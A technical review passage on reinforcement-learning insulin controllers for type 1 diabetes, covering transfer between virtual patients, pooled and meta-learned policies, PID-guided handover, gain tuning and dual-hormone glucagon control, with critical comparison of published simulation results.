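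The index is simple enough to measure in a clinic, but it may miss differences that matter. Because the dose is so small, the result probably depends as much on how fast the liver releases glucose as on how strongly insulin lowers it. Child 3 and child 5 are both in the large group, yet by the correction factors that Fox and colleagues list, one unit of insulin lowers child 3's glucose by 112 mg/dL and child 5's by only 44. Child 8, the outlier, has an unremarkable correction factor of 84.

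Basu and colleagues train the forecasting network on 10,000 simulated runs of the source patient, then use it as a first guess at how the new patient will respond. After each real dose, the controller also uses the network to predict the results of hypothetical dose sequences over the next 45 minutes, and it learns from both the real and predicted results. It can therefore try most of the riskier doses in the network instead of on the patient. Basu and colleagues update the network as data from the new patient accumulate.

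They tested the method on three patients whose sources came from the same group. A run ends as soon as glucose drops below 70 or rises above 200 mg/dL, and the main score is how long it lasts. Converted from nine-minute steps to hours, the averages are:

| Patient | Basal-bolus | PID | Transferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| Adolescent 10 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Child 10 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |

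These relative gains are large, but even the best controller loses control, by this strict standard, in under seven hours. The share of each run spent between 100 and 150 mg/dL, which Basu and colleagues call time in range, was close to half for all three methods. The comparison with basal-bolus treatment also favors the new method, because the basal-bolus settings came from the source patient. Run length doesn't distinguish an exit at 200 mg/dL from an exit at 70, so a longer run isn't necessarily safer.

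The evidence that matching matters comes from changing which patient the starting model was learned on. A model from adult 3 sped up learning in adult 6, who is in the same group, but did little for adult 8, who is in a different one. A model from adult 2, who is in adult 8's group, did help adult 8. Basu and colleagues report similar trends in children and adolescents, and conclude that without a good match it is better to learn from the patient alone. That would be dangerous advice for an online controller in a person, because Fox and colleagues' controllers often failed when they started from scratch.

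They also copied the source's policy directly, without further learning. It did well at first, but controllers that learned from the patient later overtook it. A transferred model consistently performed worse without the new patient's data than with it. Both results agree with Fox and colleagues' finding that a copied policy provides a good start, but the best eventual control needs the patient's own data.

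The forecasting network creates its own safety problem because Basu and colleagues restrict its output to between 70 and 200 mg/dL. If that limit is applied literally, the model can't predict hypoglycemia, and the controller never receives the −100 penalty for glucose below 70 when it tries an overdose in the model. The 45-minute forecast also ends before insulin's effect peaks, one to two hours after a dose. The controller therefore has to learn about serious lows from the real patient, which the model was supposed to prevent. The small doses limit the harm, since an adult can receive at most 2.5 units every nine minutes.

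Basu and colleagues' check against real data is also weak evidence about lows. A model trained on virtual adult 4 put 91.3% of one real patient's readings in the right zone (low, target or high). But it forecast only five minutes ahead, and glucose rarely changes zone in that time. They had also removed all readings outside 70 to 200.

An older approach needs no source patient. Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou (2016), in *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, tune the learner from the patient's own records by estimating how much information past insulin carries about later glucose. Their controller adjusts only the daily basal rate and the carbohydrate ratio, so it has much less to learn.

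### Learning from many patients at once

Researchers can train on a varied group of patients instead of looking for the one right source. Basu and colleagues argue against pooling patients, saying that an average model is sensitive to outliers and mainly suits average patients. Milton and Lieck (2024), in *Fully-Automated Patient-Agnostic Diabetes Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide evidence for pooling. They trained a single soft actor-critic policy for all patients, without meal announcements or fine-tuning, and tested it on virtual patients excluded from training. The policy achieved 80.3% time in range, compared with 77.3% for PID tuned to each patient.

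Milton and Lieck also give 72.7% for the method of Fox and colleagues. That figure equals the median in Fox and colleagues' own paper, so it may come from there and not from a new run under Milton and Lieck's meal schedules. PID scored almost six points higher under those schedules than in Fox and colleagues' tests, which suggests the schedules are easier. The fair comparison is therefore with PID, which Milton and Lieck's policy beat by three points. Time in range alone doesn't show how often glucose went low. But the policy beat a patient-specific controller on patients it hadn't been trained on, and because it stays fixed, it avoids the danger of fine-tuning.

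The variety of the training patients probably matters. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, policies trained on one patient per age group and applied unchanged to nine others lost 8 to 13 percentage points of time in range with seven of eight algorithms. Zhu and colleagues first train a general policy, then fine-tune it for each patient.

Training a policy on a group of similar patients is a compromise between training it on one patient and training it on all of them. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on a different medical task, scored by organ failure. Policies trained on similar patients did better than whole-population policies for 66 to 71% of patients.

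Evidence from real people also suggests that data from dissimilar patients can help, at least for forecasting. *Deep learning-based blood glucose prediction in pediatric type 1 diabetes patients* found that training first on 380 adults, then on 84 young pump users and finally on each patient gave better forecasts than using pediatric data alone. The typical error half an hour ahead was about 20 mg/dL. This result supports pooling data more than it supports letting a pooled policy set doses, because a bad forecast in a study harms nobody.

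### Training a policy to adapt quickly

Meta-learning goes further than pooling by training on many patients, aiming to adapt to the next one from very little data. *ARLPE* (Yu, Guan and colleagues, 2023) trains a general policy together with a second network that condenses a patient's records into a short numerical description. For a new patient, the controller fine-tunes on only 25 glucose samples and seeks out the experiences it can learn most from. Yu and colleagues report time in range of 98.6% for virtual adults and 97.9% for virtual adolescents.

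Such high figures depend heavily on the test. In *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the same MPC controller kept the simulator's ten adults in range 92.6% of the time when meals were moderate and announced, but 57.8% of the time when they were large and unannounced.

Lv and colleagues trained a learner on several patients and adapted it to new ones with about six days of data each. With unannounced meals of the sizes used in training (45 to 60 g of carbohydrate), it stayed in range 80.0% of the time, slightly ahead of MPC's 77.4%, and caused no hypoglycemia. Then they raised the meals to 85 to 100 g, which the learner had never encountered:

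| Large, unannounced meals | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Runs without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 57.8% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Learner trained fully on the patient | 60.3% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Learner adapted in six days | 51.5% | 10.3% | 80% |
| Adapted learner blended with MPC | 59.1% | 0.1% | 100% |

A run fails here if glucose falls below 39 or rises above 400 mg/dL at any point in two days, a much less extreme threshold than the 5 mg/dL used by Fox and colleagues. Even so, failure in a fifth of runs is alarming for a controller that had looked better than MPC the day before the meals grew. The learner fully trained on the same patient coped with the large meals, so the problem seems to be that six days of ordinary meals taught the adapted controller too little about the patient to handle larger ones.

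The blend recovers the lost safety by measuring doubt. Lv and colleagues train several versions of the learner, and the variance of the combined policy grows when the versions disagree. The controller then averages the two proposed doses, giving more weight to the more certain one:

$$\mu = \frac{\mu_{\text{learner}}\,\sigma^2_{\text{MPC}} + \mu_{\text{MPC}}\,\sigma^2_{\text{learner}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{MPC}} + \sigma^2_{\text{learner}}}$$

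If the learner proposes 3 units an hour with a variance of 4, and MPC proposes 1 unit with a variance of 1, the pump delivers a blend of 1.4 units. Most of the blend's safety came from MPC, the conventional controller. In the test with large meals, the blend had the same amount of hypoglycemia as MPC alone and increased time in range by 1.3 percentage points.

### How much to change, when to stop and how to spot a poor match

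Fine-tuning can change all of a network or only part of it. Fox and colleagues fine-tune the whole actor and critic. Freezing the early layers, which process the glucose history, and training only the last ones would limit how far dosing could drift, but it would also stop the controller from relearning how quickly the new patient absorbs a meal. Lv and colleagues use a softer restraint, penalizing changes to the weights according to how far they move from their starting values. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that keeps all the weights fixed, so the network adapts only through the growing history it receives as input.

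The strength of Lv and colleagues' penalty depends on how closely the new patient resembles the old ones. They train a classifier to distinguish the new patient's records from those of the training patients, and use it to give each old record a weight $\beta$ according to how much it looks like the new data. From the weights of $m$ old records they compute a similarity score, the normalized effective sample size:

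$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \beta_k\right)^2}{m \sum_k \beta_k^2}$$

The score is 1 if all records have equal weight and 0.1 if only 100 out of 1,000 count, each equally. A low score could warn of a poor match, but Lv and colleagues use it to strengthen the penalty, which keeps the least typical patients closest to a policy learned on other people. This limits the damage from irrelevant old data, but returning control to a conventional algorithm may be wiser for such patients. The score also requires several days of data from the new patient under the borrowed policy, whereas Basu and colleagues' index needs only one dose.

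The patient's own record is a poor guide to when fine-tuning should stop, because catastrophic failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.5% per ten-day run, 100 days of fine-tuning would have only about a 5% chance of revealing the danger, and only through a catastrophic failure. A usable stopping rule has to rely on milder signs, such as a rise in time below 70 mg/dL. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) applies a stricter principle to diabetes treatment. The user defines the behavior to avoid, and the algorithm keeps the old policy unless the data give enough confidence that the new one avoids that behavior. With a few weeks of data from one person, the algorithm would probably keep the old policy most of the time.

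Newer general methods are designed to keep the adaptation itself safe. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) allows a learner to break safety limits while it trains in simulators, but not while it adapts to a new task in the real world. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, include the learner's uncertainty about its task in the state and estimate the probability of staying safe indefinitely from that state. For insulin, the same dose at the same glucose reading could then be acceptable for a well-understood patient but forbidden for a new one. The guarantees of both methods would carry over only if the new patient resembles those in the simulator.

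## Letting a PID controller guide the early learning

A learner can also start on the patient it will treat, with a conventional controller in charge at first. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *A Blood Glucose Control Framework Based on Reinforcement Learning*, let a PID controller guide the early learning and tested the result in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Their controller ended up performing about as well as PID but no better. PID guidance may therefore be a fairly safe way to start learning, but the result does not show what a patient would gain from using the learner.

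### What Lim and colleagues built

Lim and colleagues wanted a controller that learns quickly online, needs little prior information about the patient's physiology, and avoids the many failed runs that other learning algorithms train on.

Their system first forecasts glucose using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a dual attention network, which learns how much weight to give each input. (Networks of this type usually weigh both the input variables and the past moments they come from.) The two models also supply extra variables for the learner's state. Lim and colleagues found that these variables correlate with glucose, insulin and meal intake, and with the derivatives and integrals of all three. The PID formula uses these quantities for glucose, so the models seem to have learned from data much of what an engineer would have built in by hand, along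 with the equivalent quantities for insulin and food.

A soft actor-critic learner, the type Fox and colleagues also used, then sets the dose, with a PID controller guiding it early in learning. An "adaptive safe actor" can suspend insulin or deliver an extra dose.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), a review, lists the learner's basic inputs as glucose, insulin and carbohydrate, so the system is hybrid and the user still has to announce meals. The review also reports that the reward includes a Gaussian term, which is highest at a target glucose level and falls toward zero on both sides. Because this term is never negative, it gives the learner no reason to end a run by killing the patient. But it is also symmetric. In the review's example, which is centered on 127 mg/dL, a glucose level of 70 mg/dL scores the same as 184, so the extra caution about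 lows would have to come from another part of the reward or from the safe actor.

Lim and colleagues describe the outcomes as comparable with those of PID. Emerson and colleagues list the method among those that kept time in the low range similar to or less than that of conventional controllers. It is hard to judge how much the learner contributed to these results, because PID guided the early doses and the safe actor could change the dose. Switching off the safe actor in simulation after the handover would show how well the learner doses without it.

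### Blending doses or taking turns

A PID controller could guide a learner in several ways. The pump could deliver a weighted average of the doses proposed by the PID controller and the learner, or the two could alternate in setting the dose. Training could also penalize the learner for deviating from the PID dose.

Emerson and colleagues write that Lim and colleagues gradually introduced a greater proportion of the learner's actions. This sounds most like the PID controller and the learner taking turns, though it could also describe a weighted average of their doses. The 2025 review classes the method as "switching control", meaning a switch to a safer strategy when the learner performs badly. But it gives the same label to Lv and colleagues, whose controller averages two doses, so the label doesn't show which method Lim and colleagues used. Neither account gives the length of the handover,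 and Emerson and colleagues' list of the training lengths stated in papers in this area includes none for Lim and colleagues.

The choice matters for safety. In a blend, the delivered dose is

$$a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{PID}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{learner}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the learner's share, rising from 0 to 1 during the handover. The following example is illustrative and does not come from Lim and colleagues. Virtual adult 1, whose glucose falls by 35.7 mg/dL per unit of insulin, needs a modest correction. For half an hour, PID proposes 0.2 units every five minutes, which would bring glucose to 140 mg/dL. The learner wrongly proposes 0.8 units each time.

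| Learner's share | Dose every five minutes | Extra insulin over half an hour | Resulting glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 units | none | 140 mg/dL |
| 0.25 | 0.35 units | 0.9 units | 108 mg/dL |
| 0.5 | 0.50 units | 1.8 units | 76 mg/dL |
| 0.75 | 0.65 units | 2.7 units | 44 mg/dL |
| 1 | 0.80 units | 3.6 units | 11 mg/dL |

The learner makes the same mistake in every row. Halfway through the handover, the patient's glucose would still be in range, and the sensor record would show no reason to stop. By the end, glucose could fall to a fatal level. The estimate is rough at such low levels, but the direction is clear. A schedule that raises the learner's share on fixed dates could therefore pass all its early checks and still seriously harm the patient, unless the learner corrects the mistake along the way.

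What the learner learns from this guidance depends partly on which dose its memory records. Suppose the learner's share is 0.25. It proposed 0.8 units, the pump delivered 0.35, and glucose stayed at a comfortable level. If the memory pairs that outcome with the proposed dose, the critic learns that 0.8 units is safe. The memory has to record the delivered dose instead. Even then, it contains no evidence about 0.8 units, because nobody has received that much.

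Taking turns avoids this problem because each delivered dose comes entirely from one controller, but it gives weaker protection early on. If the learner sets each dose with a probability of 0.25, the extra insulin still averages 0.9 units, but it can come in clusters. In about 4% of half-hours, the learner would set at least four of the six doses, enough to bring this adult to about 54 mg/dL or lower. Longer turns would make the clustering worse.

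A training penalty keeps the learner's policy close to PID but doesn't by itself change any dose the learner gives, so its protection depends on how well the training works.

### What the learner gains from PID's doses

With PID guidance, the patient never receives doses chosen by an untrained network alone. If PID sets the first doses, the early failure rate should be close to the 0.12% that Fox and colleagues found for PID alone, rather than the 17% or more for learning from scratch.

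The second benefit arises because soft actor-critic can learn from another controller's doses. It stores each state, dose and result in a memory and trains on random samples from it. During the weeks under PID control, this memory fills with data from ordinary days, including meals, nights and recoveries from high glucose. When soft actor-critic takes over, its critic has already been trained on the states it will encounter most often. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) normally learns only from doses that its current policy chose, so it would benefit much less from a period under PID.

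### Where guidance can fail

PID always proposes the same dose for a given glucose history, so its records rarely include the effects of different doses in the same situation. Large doses appear almost only when glucose is high or rising, and tiny doses when it is low. A critic trained on these records can learn what usually happens under PID, but it has to extrapolate to estimate what a doubled dose would have done.

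These guesses are especially dangerous because the actor favors doses with a high estimated reward. If the critic underestimates the reward of one unfamiliar dose and overestimates that of another, the actor picks the second. Emerson and colleagues describe this overestimation as a central problem of learning from fixed records. Soft actor-critic reduces it by training two critics and using the lower estimate, but both can be wrong about a dose that was not in their training data. An online learner eventually corrects the error, but only by giving the patient the dose. The patient therefore still faces some of the danger of learning from scratch, though later and with a better starting policy.

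Adding random variation to the PID controller's doses would let the critic compare different doses. Small variations are fairly safe but reveal little about the effects of larger ones, which bring back the risk PID was meant to prevent.

The learner can also pick up PID's faults. Emerson and colleagues note that PID tends to give too much insulin after meals, and Fox and colleagues make a similar point about PID controllers without safety modifications. A learner that mostly sees late, heavy doses after meals has little evidence about early ones, and a penalty for departing from PID would discourage it from dosing earlier. But Lim and colleagues' learner receives meal information that the basic PID formula doesn't use, which could help it improve on PID.

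The handover is also risky because PID compensates for the learner's mistakes while both controllers are active. If the learner gives too little insulin, glucose rises and PID gives more. Because the learner trains with these corrections in place, its policy may look adequate when it isn't. Once PID withdraws, the mistakes add up, and each one can move the patient into less familiar states, where the next dose is more likely to be wrong. The 2025 review describes this as "compounding error" in policies that learn from examples.

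Returning control to PID also carries a risk, because PID's sum of past errors keeps growing if PID calculates in the background while the learner doses. If the learner leaves glucose 40 mg/dL above target for eight hours, the sum reaches 3,840. At the illustrative integral gain from the start of this report, 0.0001 units per mg/dL, the integral term alone would then add 0.38 units every five minutes, or 4.6 units an hour. Virtual adult 1 uses about 2.1 units an hour on average, meals included. Switching to PID without correcting the sum could therefore cause the low it was meant to prevent. The standard remedy is to cap or reset the sum before the switch.

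### Deciding the learner's share by its performance

The handover from the PID controller to the learned policy could depend on the situation rather than a fixed schedule. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, by Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, combines a learned policy with a second policy that has the safety constraints built in, and a "focus module" determines how much weight each gets. For insulin, such a module could in principle give the learned policy more weight during ordinary nights, where it has plenty of data, than after an unusually large meal.

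Lops, Ramdan and colleagues, in *Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*, combine the doses proposed by a PPO learner and a small language model, with weights that depend on the spread of the learner's dose distribution. When the spread is wide, the learner's dose gets 40% of the weight and the language model's gets 60%. In most other cases the pump delivers the average of the two. The learner sets the dose alone only when its spread is narrow and the two proposals differ by less than 0.01 units a minute, so it never fully takes over from the language model.

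Lops and colleagues trained the advisor on synthetic examples in which the right dose is 0.05 units for every mg/dL of glucose above 100, plus random noise. This rule is the proportional term of a PID controller, expressed in words. At 145 mg/dL it gives 2.25 units, regardless of what the patient is about to eat. Their system is therefore close to a blend of a learner and a simple conventional controller, so its results are relevant to PID guidance.

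On ten virtual adults, it did much better than either the learner or PID alone:

| | PID | Learner | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 59.2% | 71.8% | 86.0% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 22.7% | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| Insulin | 20.7 units | 49.6 units | 56.9 units |

The comparison with PID deserves little weight because the baseline was poor. Lops and colleagues used the simulator's default gains for every patient, and their PID controller left adults below 70 mg/dL for more than a fifth of the time. Fox and colleagues' individually tuned PID kept glucose in range 71.7% of the time and below range 2% of the time, though with different meals. The insulin figures are also puzzling, because PID and the blend produced almost the same average glucose (132 and 133 mg/dL) although the blend used nearly three times as much insulin.

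The comparison with the learner alone is fairer, because both used the same safety layer. The blend still left one adult below 70 mg/dL for 11.3% of the time, compared with 0.3% under the learner alone, so blending can make an individual patient worse off. A PPO policy can also have a narrow spread and be wrong, and Lops and colleagues caution that the spread isn't a formal measure of the learner's uncertainty.

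*Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* keeps its guide permanently. The learner proposes percentage changes to a patient's insulin settings. For the carbohydrate ratio, a fixed supervisory rule adds a conservative adjustment in proportion to the dominant problem, high or low glucose. Because the rule stays in place, there is no risk of a faulty handover to the learner, but the rule also limits how far the learner can depart from it.

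### Learning the gains instead of the dose

A more cautious design leaves PID in place and lets the learner adjust its gains. Hakhverdyan, Mesbahi and White (2025) tried this with PPO in *Adaptive PID Control for Setpoint Tracking Using Reinforcement Learning*, using the Bergman model, a simpler set of glucose equations than the UVA/Padova simulator. They started with a deterministic patient, added randomness, and then tested how well policies transfer between patients. PPO struggled even in relatively simple settings when it set insulin directly, but control became significantly more stable and accurate when it set the PID gains instead.

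The PID structure helps because, with positive gains, the proportional term always gives more insulin at higher glucose, so even a badly trained learner starts with roughly the right pattern. In the first section's PID example, doubling all three gains would raise the dose from 0.26 to 0.52 units. When glucose is steady at the target with no accumulated error, the dose is zero whatever the gains, whereas a learner that sets the dose directly could give a full meal bolus.

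For the same reason, a gain-setting learner can't give insulin ahead of a meal when all three terms are zero. The design is also unsafe at some settings, because a sudden increase in the integral gain multiplies the whole accumulated sum at once, and very large gains can make glucose swing between highs and lows. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* limits this risk by restoring the baseline gains when a warning signal passes a threshold. The paper tested this on a simulated industrial process, and the warning would come later with insulin because of its long delay.

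Sharma, Suttle and Sivaranjani, in *Globally Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning with PID Control Policies*, go further by making the PID formula itself the policy, so learning adjusts only the gains. They prove that their algorithms converge to the best gains, and report faster learning than when PPO tunes the gains. Such proofs depend on assumptions about the controlled system that may not hold for a patient whose response to insulin changes with exercise or illness.

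*Precise Insulin Delivery for Artificial Pancreas* (2025) applies the same idea to a fuzzy controller, with a learner that changes its parameters at every step. *An AI embedded Wearable Dual Closed Loop Insulin* (2026) gives machine learning an even smaller role, using a neural network to forecast glucose for the next 30 minutes while PID still controls insulin release. The forecast addresses PID's main weakness, its late reaction, without letting a learner experiment with doses.

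### Starting with a copy of the conventional controller

A learner can also start as a copy of the conventional controller. Bras, Louw and Bradshaw (2024) do this for industrial processes in *Safe, visualizable reinforcement learning for process control with a warm-started actor network*. They use a PI controller, which is PID without the rate-of-change term. Its output depends only on the present error and the accumulated error, and plotting it against those two numbers gives a flat, tilted surface. They fit the actor network to that surface before reinforcement learning begins. Training then bends the surface where the data show that a different output works better, and an engineer can see the changes on a plot.

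They also keep the original PI controller running and blend its output with the learner's, using the same formula as in the example above. The copy and the original agree at the start and differ only as training changes the shape of the surface, so changing the learner's share initially has almost no effect on the output. Lim and colleagues' learner may lack this useful property.

For insulin, the copied policy would protect the patient only until the first bad update. Fitting the actor doesn't train the critic, and an untrained critic can quickly push a good policy toward bad doses. A sensible precaution is to keep the copied policy fixed until the critic has learned, then start updating the actor. Bras and colleagues also relate the actor's learning rate to the share of the process's response time that is pure delay. Their guidance would need testing on glucose because insulin acts slowly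 and its effect varies from day to day.

In a simulated heating and cooling system, *Integrated Data-Driven Framework for Automatic Controller Tuning* trains a soft actor-critic policy on top of a controller that engineers have already tuned. In designs of this type, the conventional controller still provides most of the control, and the learned policy corrects the errors that remain.

### Is matching PID enough?

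A learner that only matches PID seems to expose the patient to extra risk without any benefit. PID has three gains that an engineer can inspect, and it has been used commercially for years. If Lim and colleagues compared their system with the basic formula, matching it is an even weaker result, because Viroonluecha and colleagues note that insulin feedback improves on basic PID, and commercial systems already include it.

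A new controller that only matches an existing one on glucose control can still be useful if it is better in some other way. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a pilot randomized crossover study in which a neural-network controller kept people in range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an established MPC algorithm. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% with the network and 1.8% with MPC. The network needed a sixth of the computation, which matters for a small wearable device. Computation is not much of an argument for Lim and colleagues' system, which runs two prediction models and a learner on top of PID's simple arithmetic.

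The better reply is that even if the learner only matches PID on the day of the handover, it can keep adapting afterwards to the patient's routine and to changes in insulin sensitivity, which a fixed PID controller can't do. In Fox and colleagues' experiment, regular mealtimes helped the learner about twice as much as they helped PID, which supports the point about routine. But that learner had no PID guide and trained in simulation for far longer than a patient could wait.

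Much of the evidence on adapting to change comes from industry. Wang and Ricardez-Sandoval simulated a chemical reactor whose behavior drifts over time. Conventional PID failed to hold the target concentration, while a learner that kept retuning the gains tracked it quickly and accurately. *Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous PID Tuning* (2022) applied this approach to physical equipment. It trained a gain-setting learner on an approximate model, then fine-tuned it on a pilot-scale tank, where overshoot is less dangerous than in a patient.

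These industrial results favor learning PID's gains over replacing PID. If the benefit lies in slow adaptation, a learner that retunes a conventional controller every few days could provide much of it without choosing doses directly. The case for replacing PID has to rest on things it can't do at any setting, such as acting before a predictable meal. Lim's later work also moved toward conventional control. His publication list at UNIST, a Korean university, includes a 2023 paper on MPC with a learned model.

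Continued adaptation also carries a risk that equal performance at the handover does not show. To keep adapting, the learner has to keep varying its doses, and the risk lasts as long as the variation does. If designers switch off the variation, the controller is safer but adapts much less. A convincing test would run the guided learner well past the handover, change the virtual patient's insulin sensitivity partway through, and compare the learner with a PID controller that a clinician retunes at ordinary appointments.

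## Adding glucagon as a second hormone

Starting from a copied policy or using a PID guide makes an insulin overdose less likely, but neither can counteract one the pump has already delivered. Glucagon can, because it makes the liver break down glycogen, its stored form of glucose, and release the glucose into the blood. Zhu and colleagues trained a controller to dose both hormones, and in simulation it kept patients' glucose in range longer than a learned controller that dosed only insulin. They did not test a conventional controller with glucagon, so the study does not show how much of the gain required learning. Dual-hormone pumps with conventional controllers already perform well in people.

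### What stopping the pump cannot undo

Suppose virtual adult 1 receives two units too many at lunch, enough to lower glucose by an extra 71 mg/dL. An insulin-only pump can respond only by withholding basal insulin. This adult's basal rate is about 0.6 units an hour, so offsetting the excess would take more than three hours. Withholding insulin also acts slowly, because insulin given now has its peak effect one to two hours later, and glucose may be dangerously low by then. The person can eat to raise it, but if they are asleep they depend on an alarm to wake them.

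Glucagon starts to raise glucose within minutes, so a controller that can deliver it can reasonably give more insulin. A controller with only insulin can't raise glucose, so it has to dose cautiously and accept some high glucose. The more aggressive insulin dosing that glucagon allows is both its main attraction and its main danger.

### How the dual-hormone controller works

Zhu and colleagues use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates $Q$ for each possible dose and the controller picks the dose with the highest value. Every five minutes, the insulin-only version picks one of the five basal settings described earlier, while a standard calculator handles announced meals. The dual-hormone version has a sixth option, a glucagon dose of 0.3 µg per kilogram of body weight. For a 70 kg adult, that is 21 µg, about a fiftieth of a standard 1 mg emergency injection. A cap of 1 mg a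 day allows 47 such doses.

Because the controller picks one option at a time, it can't raise basal insulin and give glucagon in the same step. The two hormones can still work against each other, since insulin given an hour earlier is near its peak effect when the controller gives glucagon.

Plain Q-learning is prone to the overestimation that also affects soft actor-critic, because it updates each estimate using the option that looks best in the next state. Suppose three options are each worth 10, but the network puts them at 8, 10 and 13. The learner takes the 13 and passes an error of 3 back to the earlier dose. Double Q-learning picks the option with one network and takes its value from another:

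$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q_2\Big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\Big)$$

If the second network estimates the third option's value at 10, the error disappears. In this controller, the second network is an older copy of the first, updated periodically, so they share some errors and some overestimation probably remains.

Both networks are recurrent, like those of Fox and colleagues, but they are also dilated. Their three layers link readings 5, 10 and 20 minutes apart, which makes slower trends easier to learn. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, this design gave more time in range than a standard recurrent network or a network without memory.

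Two settings make the controller short-sighted. The networks receive only the past hour of glucose, meals, insulin and glucagon, so a lunch bolus drops out of the input at about the time its effect peaks. The discount factor is 0.9 per five-minute step, compared with 0.99 for Fox and colleagues, so glucose an hour after a dose carries 28% of the weight of glucose now, and glucose two hours after carries 8%. Most of insulin's effect comes when glucose has little weight in the reward, whereas glucagon acts quickly enough for its effect to count almost in full. Some of the apparent benefit of glucagon could therefore come from settings that are poorly suited to insulin alone. Retraining the insulin-only version with a longer history and a discount factor of 0.99 would show whether it does.

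### From an average patient to a particular one

The learner first trains for 1,500 simulated days on the simulator's average adult or average adolescent, choosing half its actions at random at the start and 1% by the end. It then fine-tunes on each patient for 30 days. One sentence in the paper also lists the individual virtual patients among those used in the first stage, so the learner may already have trained on the test patients before fine-tuning.

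For fine-tuning, the learner's memory starts full of records from the general stage, and the new patient's records gradually replace them. The learner retrains most often on the records it predicted worst, which should help it learn from rare episodes of low glucose that ordinary random sampling would mostly miss. Zhu and colleagues can also leave the network's early layers unchanged, because they found that those layers encode responses that apply to all patients, such as suspending insulin when glucose is heading low.

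Two fixed rules override the learner when it moves to an individual patient. The pump suspends basal insulin when glucose is below 80 mg/dL and withholds glucagon when glucose is above 160. Both rules use only the current reading, so a patient at 150 mg/dL and falling fast could still receive basal insulin at the double rate. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding trends and forecasts to the rules in practice.

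### What glucagon added in simulation

Zhu and colleagues tested the finished controllers for 90 days on ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents. The baseline was low-glucose suspension, in which the pump delivers a preset basal rate and stops when glucose is low:

| | Low-glucose suspension | Learned, insulin only | Learned, both hormones |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adults** | | | |
| Time in range | 77.6% | 80.9% | 85.6% |
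| Time below 70 mg/dL | 2.87% | 2.06% | 1.92% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 19.6% | 17.0% | 13.8% |
| **Adolescents** | | | |
| Time in range | 55.5% | 65.9% | 78.8% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 6.93% | 5.51% | 2.64% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 37.6% | 28.6% | 18.5% |

In adults, glucagon hardly changed the time spent in hypoglycemia. The two learned controllers differed by about two minutes a day, which is not statistically significant. The standard deviation between patients rose from 1.33 to 1.90 percentage points, so some adults may have had more hypoglycemia with glucagon than without it. Adults benefited mostly from spending less time with high glucose.

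Glucagon raises glucose, yet adding it reduced the time spent above 180 mg/dL. This is probably because the learner gave more insulin once it had glucagon to protect against lows. Zhu and colleagues report no totals for either hormone, so their results can't confirm this.

Adding glucagon reduced the time adolescents spent both above and below range. It roughly halved their time below range, by 41 minutes a day. Without glucagon, the learned controller's reduction in adolescents' hypoglycemia was not statistically significant, although the abstract reports a significant decrease in every scenario.

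The three adult figures for the dual-hormone controller add up to 101.3%, so at least one is wrong. If the mistake is in time in range, the correct value is about 84.3%, and glucagon added 3.3 points in adults instead of 4.6.

The simulated meals may also have hidden some of glucagon's value. Zhu and colleagues let the carbohydrate estimates vary from 30% too low to 10% too high, so the calculator seldom gave a bolus much too large for the meal. The example at the start of this report, an estimate of 60 g for a 40 g meal, is 50% too high and could not have occurred. The virtual patients' sensitivity to insulin did vary, which can make a correct bolus excessive. But a test with badly overestimated meals, or with boluses for meals the patient then skipped, would better show how well glucagon protects against an overdose.

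### How much of the gain comes from learning

More than half of the improvement in time in range came from adding glucagon. In adults, the learned insulin-only controller gained 3.4 percentage points over the baseline, and glucagon added another 4.6. In adolescents, the insulin-only controller gained 10.4 points and glucagon added another 13.0.

Even the smaller share overstates what learning achieved, because the baseline was low-glucose suspension rather than a modern closed-loop system. Suspension can stop basal insulin but never raise it. A PID or MPC controller can do both, and might have improved on this baseline by as much without any learning.

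Separating the effect of glucagon from the effect of learning requires testing a conventional controller and a learned one on the same patients, each with and without glucagon. Zhu and colleagues tested only the learned controller in both forms, explaining that other groups' controllers and test scenarios are hard to reproduce. However, they based their glucagon dose and cap on a 2017 paper about coordinated insulin and glucagon control. Pau Herrero is an author of both papers, so at least one suitable conventional controller was readily available for comparison.

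They mention an earlier reinforcement learning controller that adjusted both basal and meal insulin and kept virtual adults in range 89% of the time. The conditions were different, so that figure isn't directly comparable with their 85.6%, but it suggests that controlling meal boluses could help as much as adding a second hormone.

Human studies supply some of the missing comparison because their devices run on conventional controllers. The most direct approach is to test one device with and without glucagon. Medical Device Network describes a trial in which ten adults did this at home with the iLet, using insulin alone and then insulin with dasiglucagon, a modified glucagon, in separate periods. A trial of ten people can check that the dosing works but is too small to measure a change in severe low blood sugar.

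Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a much larger meta-analysis of 65 randomized trials with 3,623 participants. Automated insulin delivery raised time in range by 11.7 points on average, with particularly favorable effects in dual-hormone systems. Because this comparison is between trials with different participants and control treatments, it is weaker evidence about glucagon than a direct test. It still shows that a controller doesn't need reinforcement learning to make good use of glucagon.

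### Bihormonal pumps in people

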